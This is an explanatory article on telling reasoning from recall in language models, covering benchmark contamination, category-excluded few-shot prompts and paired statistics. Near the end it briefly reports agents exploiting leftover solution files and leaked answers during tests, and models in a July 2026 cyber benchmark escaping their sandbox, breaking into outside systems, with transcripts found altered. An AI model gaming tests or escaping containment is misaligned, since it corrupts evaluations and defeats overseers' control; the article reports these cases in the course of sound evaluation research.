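# Testing Whether Language Models Reason or Recall: Benchmarks That Leave the Problem's Category out of the Prompt

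## What it means for a model to have seen a similar problem

Researchers measure what language models can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. A model that scores well may have worked the answers out, or it may have reused something it had seen before, either the problem itself or a method from a similar one. The difference matters for predicting how the model will do on problems nobody has written up yet, but the score is the same either way. Researchers have therefore designed tests that control what a model has seen. In one design, the tester shows the model a few solved examples, all from other kinds of problem. The model could still have seen a similar problem in several other ways, and how much the test achieves depends on them.

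### Training, prompts and chains of thought

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, which takes most of the computing power, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes pretraining four open models on 22 trillion tokens each.

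Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen material, often questions paired with good answers, and the model learns to imitate those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a person or an automatic check scores each one, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and code, an automatic check can test whether the final number is right or the program passes its tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a growing share of recent progress has come from these later stages and from extra computation at the time of use.

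After training, a model's weights stay fixed unless the developers train it further. A prompt is the text the model responds to. In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains only the question. In few-shot testing, it also contains a handful of solved problems, called prompt examples, before the question. If these examples change the model's answers, the change comes from the prompt and not from the weights. This is called in-context learning.

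A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps written between a problem and its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, included such steps in the examples in their prompts. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The steps are that 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model is then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example gave only the final answer, but when the example included the steps, it wrote out its own and reached 9. Developers have since trained models to write such steps without any example.

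### Four degrees of exposure

A model has "seen" a problem if the problem, or something like it, was in its training data or is in its prompt. How much this helps the model depends on how similar that text is to the problem it has to solve.

Suppose a benchmark includes the number-theory problem of finding the last digit of 7⁵⁰. The last digits of the powers of 7 run 7, 9, 3, 1 and then repeat, so the cycle has length four. Dividing 50 by 4 leaves remainder 2, so the answer is the second digit in the cycle, 9.

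| Degree | What the model met earlier | What it can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Same item | "What is the last digit of 7⁵⁰?" | The answer, 9, if the answer came with it |
| Reworded duplicate | "Multiply fifty sevens together. Which digit stands in the ones place?" | The same answer, under different words |
| Same category | "What is the last digit of 3⁴¹?" | The method, but not the answer |
| Shared solution segment | "Today is Tuesday. What day is it in 50 days?" | One step: divide by the length of the cycle and keep the remainder |

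Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close relatives of them, in a model's training data. The simplest case is an exact copy of a test item. A semantic duplicate has the same content as a test item in different wording, and it is hard to catch because the usual filters compare strings. The K2 Team's filter looked for a run of eight tokens that a training document shared with a benchmark item, extended the match, scored it and deleted any document above a threshold. The team states that paraphrased or translated items escape this filter. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran several published filters over semantic duplicates they had already identified, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Their definition covers more than rewording, since they count a training text as a duplicate if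 learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. A general rule for the last digit of 7ⁿ would therefore qualify.

Task contamination, a term from Li and Flanigan, is the presence in training data of other examples of the same task, even if the test items themselves are absent. The 3⁴¹ case is an example. A problem category is whatever group of problems a benchmark's authors treat as one kind, and problems in the same category may not help with each other. Number theory, for instance, also includes the question of how many divisors 360 has, which doesn't help with finding last digits. The calendar question would probably be in another category, but its solution includes the step needed to find a last digit. A reusable piece of a solution, such as a lemma, a code fragment or a run of steps, is called a solution segment, and the same segment can appear in solutions to problems from different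 categories.

Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) measured three of these degrees in *When Benchmarks Leak*. They fine-tuned models on general instruction data mixed with a small set of leaked benchmark items, each repeated up to five times. They also trained a clean version of each model on the same amount of data without the leaked items. The table gives accuracy for the Mistral model with each leaked item repeated three times. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test across many academic and professional subjects.

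| Relation of test items to leaked items | TruthfulQA, clean → leaked | MMLU, clean → leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Same items | 28.7% → 97.6% | 45.1% → 89.2% |
| Same content, reworded | 24.9% → 97.1% | 43.4% → 87.5% |
| Other items from the same benchmark | 26.9% → 86.1% | 40.6% → 47.5% |

Rewording barely lowered the leaked model's score. Exposure to other items from the same benchmark helped enormously on TruthfulQA but rather little on MMLU, probably because TruthfulQA's questions all reward the same wariness, while knowing one MMLU subject helps little with another. Three repeats in a short fine-tuning run are much heavier exposure than a stray web page gets in a corpus of trillions of tokens, so the table ranks the degrees better than it predicts the size of the effect in a commercial model. The scheme also has no level for shared solution segments, which are harder to isolate because a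 step such as dividing by a cycle length appears in clock puzzles, calendar problems and much of introductory programming.

### Four routes by which exposure arrives

**Pretraining.** Benchmark items get into the corpus through web pages that quote them, synthetic data that developers generate from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include test questions. The K2 Team scanned its data and, by its main count, removed 88,625 documents, mostly for overlap with MMLU and a harder version of it. This is a tiny share of the corpus. Even in the worst dataset, only 0.026% of documents had matches. But the count covers only near-verbatim copies, so the filter would not catch the 3⁴¹ problem.

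Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which follow pretraining, use far less text, much of it close in form to a benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, verbatim in the reinforcement-learning data of the open model Olmo 3. Its developers had run a standard filter and have since corrected the error. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* that researchers had largely overlooked contamination through reinforcement learning. Pretraining and fine-tuning both raise the probability of the exact training text, which leaves a trace that detectors can look for. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever output earns a reward, and older detectors did little better than guessing on it. It can also erase earlier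 traces. In one run in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a detector that separated leaked from clean items with a score of 91% (50% is chance) fell to near chance after 280 further steps of reinforcement learning. If such a detector finds no contamination in a model with that history, the result is therefore weak evidence that the model is clean.

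Of the ways a model can see a similar problem, the tester completely controls only the examples in the prompt. Few-shot tests often take these examples from the benchmark's own training questions. A model given a question about 7⁵⁰ may therefore have the worked solution to the same question about 3⁴¹ directly above it, and can then answer mostly by swapping the numbers.

An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a store of notes. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded what an Alibaba research agent fetched while answering medical exam questions. On MedMCQA, an older and widely copied benchmark, the agent found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions. It scored 97.5% on those questions and 84.4% on the ones where it found only links to benchmark-related sites. The paper estimates that such leaks inflated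 scores by up to 4% overall across six benchmarks. This comparison assumes that the groups of questions are equally hard, which looks doubtful, since the agent scored only 61.7% where it found the question without the answer. Perhaps it searched more on questions it found difficult.

A memory system can deliberately expose a model to similar problems. The system in *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) has a model attempt training problems and sorts them by category. For each, it stores a strategy that should work on any problem of the same type and a check for the most common mistake, without the details of the original problem. A stored strategy for powers would give the model the same kind of exposure as the 3⁴¹ case.

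A category-excluded prompt contains only examples from categories other than the test problem's. This keeps the model from seeing a problem of the same category in the prompt, but if the test problem asks for a last digit, the model may still have trained on thousands of last-digit problems, and an agent may still look one up. The prompt can also include a similar problem from another category. A calendar puzzle, for example, would show the model the remainder step it needs to find a last digit.

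### Recall and reasoning as things a test can tell apart

Recall means producing an answer or part of a solution by reproducing stored or visible material. Reasoning means reaching an answer through steps that fit the new problem and would change correctly if the problem changed. Both definitions describe behaviour, so a tester can apply them without knowing what happens inside the model. For example, the last digit of 7⁵⁰ is 9, and the last digit of 7⁵¹ is 3. A model that still answers 9 when the exponent changes from 50 to 51 is probably recalling. If the question is reworded but the numbers stay the same, the answer should still be 9. A single edit isn't enough to establish reasoning, since a model that answers 3 may have seen 7⁵¹ as well.

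*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026), a guide for researchers, instead distinguishes memorization, comprehension and reasoning. Memorization is near-exact reproduction of text, and it fails when the wording changes more than slightly. Comprehension is a learned association that survives paraphrase but needs no step-by-step work. Reasoning is a search in which a system starts from an input x, moves through states s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on, choosing each step based on the last state, and halts at the first state that passes a stopping test. The number of steps must depend on the problem. For example, someone looking for the cycle of last digits in the powers of 7 writes 7, 9, 3, 1, 7 and stops because 7 has repeated. For powers of 4, the list is 4, 6, 4, so the search ends sooner. The guide argues that a single pass through a network cannot do this in general because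 its depth is fixed, and that evaluators should therefore examine the chain of thought as well as the final answer.

Their account of contamination follows from these terms. A model that has seen 3 problems in the style of GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, may still have to search for a solution to the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 can solve the next one by pattern completion, which they liken to muscle memory. On this view, task contamination turns a test of reasoning into a test of comprehension, and test items in the training data turn it into a test of memorization.

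The contrast is a thought experiment, and the guide does not measure where between 3 and 10,000 the change happens. A fair objection is that a pupil who has done 10,000 last-digit problems also answers quickly, and no teacher would accuse that pupil of reciting. By the behavioural definition, a model that handles any base and any exponent correctly is reasoning, however much practice it has had. The guide's definition may put the same model under comprehension. The difference between reasoning and comprehension shows on a problem that the 10,000 did not prepare the model for, such as the last digit of 7 raised to the power 7⁷, where the remainder step has to work on the exponent too. Under either definition, leaving the category out of the prompt does not make a number-theory problem unfamiliar to a model that trained on 10,000 of them.

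### Why many answers mix the two

Most solutions combine recalled steps with new ones. In the 7⁵⁰ problem, nearly everyone recalls that 7 × 7 = 49, and the remainder step was learned earlier, but the decision to apply it to 50 and a cycle of four is specific to this problem. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) makes the same observation about Minerva, an early mathematics model. Minerva's solutions relied on memorised facts such as the values of square roots, and the paper suggests that strong performance should combine such facts with newly built solutions. It reports little evidence that Minerva had memorised whole problems.

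Models can also learn whole procedures from training data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how strongly each of 5 million pretraining documents influenced two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The answers to the factual questions often appeared in the 500 most influential documents (55% of questions for the smaller model, 30% for the larger), but the answers to the mathematical questions almost never did. Documents that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence the others, and many of them showed how to compute a slope in formulas or code. The models were reusing a method with each question's numbers. The questions were easy and the models already answered them reliably, so results may differ for harder problems.

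Reused pieces can also cause errors. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that goes through a list of fruits one by one and then states the wrong number of pitangas, apparently because the words "appearing 5" are common in its pretraining text. In the paper's analysis, this influence of the immediately preceding words was the main source of error for up to 67% of wrong tokens. A wrong token early in a chain of thought can also cause errors in later steps.

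*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports tests on school word problems that models had answered correctly without writing any steps. After one number was changed, a 32-billion-parameter model still gave the old answer to 32% of the English questions, and this fell to 20% when it could write out its steps. About a tenth of the changes didn't affect the correct answer, so the true share of outdated answers is somewhat lower.

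Recall may even use the same mechanisms as calculation. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on four-digit addition with 5% of the sums deliberately wrong, until the networks reproduced the wrong sums almost perfectly. For about half of these items, the researchers could still read off the correct first digit partway through the network, and the memorised error took over only at the final layer.

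## How a test leaves the problem's category out of the prompt

Most solutions mix recalled steps with new ones, so a model's score under a single prompt is weak evidence of where its steps came from. A tester learns more by giving the model the same problems several times, with different examples in the prompt each time, and comparing the scores. One of these versions is the category-excluded prompt, which contains no examples from the problem's category.

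### Building the prompt

Every problem needs a category label before a test can leave its category out of the prompt. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from US school competitions, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Each problem has a worked solution, a difficulty level from 1 to 5 and one of seven subject labels: prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, and precalculus. Other researchers use finer labels. In *Omni-MATH* (2024), Gao, Song and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 4,428 olympiad problems into a tree of mathematical fields. *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024) divides MATH into 114 skills.

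The tester then has to choose how much to exclude from the prompt. If the test problem is to find the last digit of 7⁵⁰, excluding its subject removes all number theory examples and leaves, say, problems about the area of a triangle. Excluding only its skill removes last-digit problems but leaves problems such as counting the divisors of 360, from which the model may still pick up some useful number theory. A tree of fields allows choices in between, because the tester can measure how close an example is to the test problem by the length of the path they share from the root, as Gao and colleagues did.

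The next step is to choose the examples. For MATH, *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025) describes drawing a same-category example at random from the training problems that share the test problem's subject and level. To exclude the category, the example can be drawn from any other subject at the same level, as in *Self-Demos* (2024). But Hendrycks and colleagues assigned levels within each subject, from 1 for its easiest problems to 5 for its hardest, and they note that prealgebra is generally easier than precalculus. A level-3 prealgebra problem is therefore probably too easy an example for a level-3 precalculus problem.

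The difficulty of the examples can itself affect accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy on a sample of 500 olympiad problems rose when Gao and colleagues gave it harder examples, then fell slightly with the hardest group. If the same-category examples are harder than the others, the tester will mistake an effect of difficulty for an effect of category. To avoid this, the tester can ignore the printed difficulty levels and match examples by how often a reference model solves them without help. The tester should also control for prompt length, because a longer prompt can lower accuracy by itself.

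The last step is to check for shared solution segments. Before the run, the tester can list the steps in each example's solution and remove any example that contains a key step of the test problem, such as the remainder step in the calendar puzzle. After the run, the tester can look for copied steps in the chain of thought. *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses a second model to sort each sentence into one of four groups: reciting a prompt example, applying a fact or procedure directly, stating a general pattern, or applying a pattern stated earlier. The second model gets only a summary of the examples, so it could miss a copied step that the summary leaves out. It also cannot detect a step that the tested model recalled from training, which would probably count as direct application.

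### Five prompts and the differences between them

The tester runs the same problems under five prompts, keeping the instructions and settings the same. For the last digit of 7⁵⁰, the prompts could look like this.

| Prompt | What comes before the test problem | What the difference from the row above isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | Only the instructions | |
| Format-only | Four examples with "xxx" in place of the questions and steps, each ending "So the answer is …" | Format |
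| Other-category | Four solved problems from other subjects | What any worked solution adds, such as the habit of writing out steps |
| Same-category | Four solved number theory problems, including the last digit of 3⁴¹ | Category knowledge |
| Near-duplicate | The same, but one example is the test problem in other words, with its solution | Copying |

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows why a test needs a format-only prompt. Common scoring scripts for GSM8K take the last number in a model's output as its answer. Models without examples often put the answer in a box, as instructed, and the script could then pick up the wrong number. Examples raised the scores, but when Cheng and colleagues corrected the script, the prompt without examples scored higher. Under the old scoring, accuracy fell as they masked more of the examples, but leaving just the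 phrase "So the answer is" still helped. A tester who compared only other-category examples with no examples could have reported this effect of the answer format as a gain in reasoning.

With the scoring corrected, examples from the training set did not consistently improve recent strong models' results on GSM8K or MATH, no matter how Cheng and colleagues selected them. Some weaker or older models, such as LLaMA2-7B, did improve. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" barely hurt a 72-billion-parameter model's performance, which suggests that the model made little use of them. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) similarly found no improvement from large numbers of examples on a 500-problem subset of MATH, on GSM8K, or on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

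If a model ignores its examples, its same-category and other-category scores will be equal, and the tester might conclude that the model doesn't depend on category knowledge. The near-duplicate prompt guards against this mistake by including a solved near-copy of the test problem. A model that uses its examples should score higher with this prompt, unless its score was already near the maximum. If the score doesn't rise, the differences between the other prompts' scores are uninformative too.

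A test can also use a near-duplicate of a solved example to check whether a model copies the answer or follows the method. If the example shows that the last digit of 7⁵¹ is 3, a model that then answers 3 for 7⁵⁰ has probably copied, because the correct answer is 9.

### A worked example on MATH

The following example uses invented numbers. A tester runs 500 MATH problems under both the same-category and other-category prompts. The sample is the same size as MATH500, the subset that *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) uses as its test set.

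| | Solved with other-category examples | Not solved with other-category examples |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with same-category examples | 300 | 40 |
| Not solved with same-category examples | 25 | 135 |

Accuracy is 68.0% (340/500) with same-category examples and 65.0% (325/500) with other-category examples. The 3.0-point gap comes only from the 65 problems where the two prompts gave different results. The model solved 40 of these only with same-category examples and 25 only with other-category examples, and (40 − 25)/500 = 0.03.

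The standard error of a paired difference uses the same counts. With b = 40, c = 25 and n = 500,

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(65 − 0.45) / 500 ≈ 0.016,

or about 1.6 points. The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from about −0.1 to 6.1 points. So the result fits no effect of category at all, and it also fits an effect twice as large as the one observed.

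Running both prompts on the same problems makes the estimate much more precise. With a different set of 500 problems for each prompt, the standard error would be about 3.0 points and the interval would run from about −2.8 to 8.8. Using 2,000 problems with the same proportions would narrow the paired interval to about 1.4 to 4.6. Results for individual subjects would be less precise, because an even split of the 500 problems leaves about 71 per subject, with a standard error of over 4 points for each. A claim such as "geometry depends on examples but algebra doesn't" would therefore need far more data.

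The model solved 25 problems only with other-category examples, perhaps because those examples helped or perhaps because its answers vary from run to run. The tester can check by running the same-category prompt twice, drawing new examples each time. If about 30 problems change in each direction between those two runs, most of the 65 disagreements are noise. The formula above also leaves out the variation between sets of examples, so several draws are better than one.

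MATH works for this illustration because its problems are labeled, but it is too easy for a real test of this kind today. Gao and colleagues cite 94.8% accuracy for OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model. At that rate, a model given no examples fails about 26 of 500 problems, and examples could help only on those.

### What success and failure can mean

A problem's category may appear in the model's training data as well as in the prompt. The table compares these two main sources and lists the explanations that remain possible if the model succeeds.

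| | Category in the prompt | Category absent from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Category in the training data | Copying from the prompt, recall from training, or reasoning | Recall from training, or reasoning |
| Category absent from the training data | Learning the method from the prompt, or reasoning | Reasoning with methods from other categories |

Leaving the category out of the prompt moves a test from the left column to the right, but it can't move a test from the top row to the bottom, and well-known benchmarks nearly always belong in the top row. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Asked to solve problem 66 of the coding benchmark HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered it and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order. The paper counts a test item as leaked only if the model reproduces it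 completely, so it misses paraphrases and other problems of the same kind, which are surely more common. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that solution fragments and discussions can stay in training data after developers remove the original questions. For models whose weights are closed, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) conclude in *Benchmark Contamination* that an honest report of overlap with the training data must often read "unknown".

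Suppose a model gets four geometry examples and still finds the last digit of 7⁵⁰ by the cycle method. It may have worked out the method or learned it in training, but it can't have taken it from a number theory example in the prompt. This is worth knowing, particularly for weaker models, though it doesn't show that the model reasoned. Nwadike and colleagues add that many items in popular question sets ask for a definition or fact, which a model can recall whatever its prompt contains.

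Failure also has several possible explanations. The model may lack the skill, in which case same-category examples may help it succeed, and a large gap between its scores on the two prompts would be a sign of this. Or the model may have the skill but be misled by the examples, in which case it should do better without any.

*From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a case in which a prompt example misled the model. The test problem asked about numbers that use the digits 1 to 8 and are divisible by 22. The example used the same digits but asked for the smallest difference between two four-digit numbers, and its solution split the digits into two groups that each sum to around 18. The model copied this step and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must both sum to 18. That conclusion is correct, because divisibility by 11 forces both sums to be 18, although the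 paper treats it as a mistake. However, the model ignored the condition that the last digit be even. The example misled the model because its wording was similar to the test problem's, and a category label would not have caught this.

The remaining possibility is that the category is harder. To check this, the tester can compare the model's scores across categories when the prompt contains no examples, or look at how long the solutions are. A test on office work shows how much the conclusion depends on the categories' difficulty and on how the tester separates them.

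### Unseen types and unseen categories on WorkArena

WorkArena is a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks on a business website, such as ordering a laptop or sorting a list of users. In *Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a helper model that rewrites a cluttered web page into a short description of the buttons and fields the agent needs. They did not train the agent. They held tasks out of the helper's training instead of out of a prompt, but they still had to make the same choice about the level at which to exclude them.

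WorkArena's 33 task types were sorted into seven categories: dashboards, menus, service catalogue, knowledge base, forms, sorting lists and filtering lists. The helper trained on 13 types. Another 14 types were new to it but belonged to categories it had trained on. The remaining six made up the whole filtering category, so their category was new to it too. Each type had five test tasks.

| Agent | Unseen types (70 tasks), without → with helper | Unseen category (30 tasks), without → with helper |
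|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.7% → 42.9% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 14.5% → 37.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Excluding a whole category seems to show that the helper's skill doesn't carry over to new tasks, though a tester who excluded only task types would conclude that it does. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to a hidden menu that the agent has to open before it can set a filter. The helper's training didn't include this menu, and the helper left the necessary button out of its descriptions.

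That explanation is plausible, but the agents also scored zero without the helper, so the filtering tasks may have been too hard for them. In the task list of *WorkArena* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, a hand-written script needs on average 13 to 20 actions for the filtering tasks, depending on the type, and about 7 for sorting a list of assets. If an agent fails every task, a small amount of transfer would not show in its score. GPT-4o's gain of 7.2 points on unseen types is also smaller than it looks, since it amounts to five of 70 tasks.

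The category boundary is a choice. WorkArena's own list puts filtering and sorting in one category, "Lists". Under that grouping, the filtering tasks, with the same zeros, would count as unseen types in a familiar category. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) divides the benchmark differently, into 24 training tasks and 7 test tasks. The training tasks include at least five filtering tasks and four sorting tasks, so its agents practise both before the test. All three divisions are reasonable, but a score on "unseen tasks" means something different in each.

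### How the category comes back

Even a carefully built prompt can reveal a problem's category, most simply when several subjects share a method. Three of MATH's seven subjects are kinds of algebra, so the prompt for an intermediate algebra problem may include an algebra example that uses the same factoring trick. A tester can merge the three subjects to address this, but then has fewer categories to draw examples from.

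Models can also write their own examples, as in Self-Demos. The tester controls the examples in the prompt but not the ones the model adds. Some of the model's examples may well belong to the test problem's category, and the model can only have built them from what it learned in training.

Memory systems can also supply stored experience from the problem's category. *EMMA* (2026) describes a memory for teams of agents and keeps all training tasks out of its evaluation sets. On BBEH-mini, a reasoning benchmark with 23 categories of 20 problems, it uses 4 problems from each category for training and 16 for evaluation, so every category appears in both. This split is a sensible way to measure whether memory helps with familiar kinds of work, but a tester who wants to exclude a category must also delete or block everything in memory from that category.

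Leaks through web search are the hardest to prevent. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) studied agents from the search company Perplexity on three public benchmarks. It counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. This happened on about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions in over a hundred fields, about 1% in the factual quiz SimpleQA, and 2% to 4% in GPQA.

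To test whether the copies mattered, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the affected questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%, which rules out the objection that those questions were simply easier. They also ran all the questions with no search, with Hugging Face as the only source, and with only pages older than the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, scores fell when search was limited to older pages but stayed well above the scores without search. So some of the gain from search came from pages that appeared after the benchmark, possibly copies and discussions of its questions. GPQA scores barely changed in any condition. The comparison using older pages is less precise than the others because Perplexity's date filter relies on page metadata, which can be missing.

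Wang and colleagues later looked beyond one website and separated three grades of leak in their medical tests: a search result that points to a benchmark, a page that contains the question without its answer, and a page that contains both. Only the last reliably helped. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time when it found such a page and 79% one turn later. Among commercial systems, Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a medical licensing benchmark. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could hardly have raised its score. Valyu, which appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on MedQA but a 78% leakage rate on a benchmark whose questions come from PubMed articles.

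These studies look only for the test question itself. That is too narrow for a test that leaves out the category, because an agent asked for the last digit of 7⁵⁰ can find a school website that explains the cycle method. A leak detector wouldn't flag that page, even though it reveals the category the prompt left out. The tester has to switch off search or give the agent a fixed collection of documents with the category removed.

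Switching off search isn't always enough. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that agents on the hacking benchmark Cybench had discovered a solution string in a configuration file left in the test environment. When search is on, an agent may also find guesses that earlier agents made about the same problem. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's observation that some commercial sites turn search queries into permanent pages. Those pages can then turn up in a later agent's search results.

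A leak doesn't always change the outcome, though. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports finding 11 unintended solutions in a multi-agent run of BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches. After it blocked the leaks and reran those problems, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Rerunning the problems is a better way to measure the effect of leaks than counting them, since a count would have discounted all 11 answers.

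Angulo and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's makers cannot certify it against this kind of exposure, because exposure depends on what one model did in one run. They ask evaluators to attach the record to the score, with a review of the transcripts. Transcripts can be unreliable too. In July 2026, models on a cyber benchmark escaped their isolated environment and broke into outside systems, and independent investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. Accounts differ on whether the break-in reached an answer key, and the developers had deliberately relaxed the safety settings, so the case doesn't show how often this happens. Angulo and colleagues also had two outside coders check model reports and evaluation papers for five kinds of contamination, including answers that a model finds during the test. No document covered all five. The coders often disagreed about which kinds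 applied to a document, so the audit's finer percentages are less reliable.

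## Experiments with prompt examples from other categories

Researchers have mostly put examples from other categories into a prompt to raise scores, often because they had no solved examples of the task at hand. Few studies ran all five comparison prompts described above, so most answer only part of the question. Most of the work dates from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date. But a tester who uses such prompts today still has to work out why they help.

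### Other subjects in MATH and other functions of a tool

*Self-Demos* comes closest to a category-excluded test. It tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 1,000 MATH problems, with examples from the same difficulty level but a different subject. It also introduced a test of tool use, built because its contents were less likely to be in the training data. A tool here is an online service with several functions, such as a map service that can measure a distance, search near a place or plan a route. The model received a description of all the functions, three solved requests that used some of them, and a new request that needed a function missing from the examples. For instance, after seeing how to ask for the distance from Beijing to Shanghai, it had to ask for a driving route from Big Ben to Tower Bridge.

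| Prompt | MATH | Tool use (1,057 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 33.0% | 64.5% |
| No examples, plus "let's think step by step" | 33.9% | 66.1% |
| Other-category examples | 35.1% | 71.9% |
| Other-category examples, plus examples the model wrote itself | 37.9% | 75.1% |

The last row is the paper's own method. The gain from other-subject examples on MATH is weak evidence, because the researchers copied the scores for the two prompts without examples from *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which may have used different test problems. Even if both papers had tested 1,000 problems, the difference between 33.0% and 35.1% would be about one standard error.

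The tool-use gain is better supported, because the same researchers ran every prompt on the same requests and 7.4 points is more than three standard errors. But a response counted as fully correct only if it matched the expected function calls, and a solved request for a distance shows the model how to write a function call. Without that example, GPT-3.5 may have understood the route request but written the call in the wrong notation.

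The paper doesn't test a prompt with a fixed set of same-subject examples. The closest it comes is a prompt containing the five training problems most similar to each test question. With that prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 37.0% or 38.1% on MATH, depending on the search method, 2 to 3 points above its score with the other-subject prompt. The comparison is rough because a similar problem can come from a different subject and because the other-subject prompt, judging by its length, held only about three examples. Still, GPT-3.5 scored nearly as high without any same-subject examples in the prompt, though it had very likely trained on some problems from the same subjects.

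### One example from a different task

*Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks* (Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024) takes the prompt example from a different task from the one being tested. It pairs ten source tasks, such as sorting news by topic or labelling parts of speech, with five target tasks, including medical exam questions and judging the sentiment of financial news. Each prompt contains a description of the source task, one solved example of it, a description of the target task and the test question. The example is the one closest in meaning to the question among 10,000 candidates.

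| Model | No example | One example from another task | One example from the target task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 18.4% | 38.1% | 45.2% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 47.5% | 56.4% | 65.5% |
| GPT-3.5 (an earlier version) | 69.8% | 72.0% | 74.8% |

The middle column averages all fifty pairs of tasks. Chatterjee and colleagues report its relative gains over the first column as 107%, 18.6% and 3.2%, which makes the smallest model seem to have learned a great deal from unrelated tasks.

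The scores on single tasks suggest a simpler explanation, that the examples helped the model give valid answers rather than solve the problems. MedMCQA, the medical benchmark, has four options per question, so blind guessing would score about 25%. LLaMA-2 7B scored 4.2% without an example, so it must often have failed to give any valid option. With an example from another task it scored 27% on average, hardly better than guessing. Even an example of part-of-speech labelling, which can't have taught it any medicine, raised its score to 26.2%.

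GPT-3.5's accuracy rose on only one of the five target tasks, financial sentiment, where it gained 16 points on average. On the other four, its accuracy stayed level or fell by up to 2 points.

Some of the pairs are also too similar to count as different categories. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are an easier and a harder set of science questions from one collection, and an ARC-Easy example in the prompt raised LLaMA-2 7B's score on ARC-Challenge from 4.6% to 43.6%. With only the five source tasks that share neither topic nor format with any target, the relative gains were 80.5%, 11.4% and 0.5%.

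The format of an example can also lower accuracy. After a part-of-speech example, LLaMA-2 13B answered a question about financial sentiment with a string of part-of-speech tags. With such examples, its accuracy on financial sentiment fell from 65.4% to 2.2%.

### Larger models gained more in a 2026 study

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, found the opposite trend. They tested models on one reasoning benchmark using examples from another, in 25 combinations of source and target. Five of their six benchmarks test some form of logical deduction, and the sixth is GSM8K. For each question, they used one of three search methods to pick examples from the source benchmark. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with a prompt without examples, for Google's open Gemma 3 models at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each range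 runs from the worst to the best combination of source and search method.

| Target benchmark | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Deduction | −19.7 to +7.0 | −9.0 to +7.0 | +6.3 to +12.3 |
| ProntoQA | −27.6 to +2.8 | −4.0 to +1.4 | −0.8 to +1.8 |
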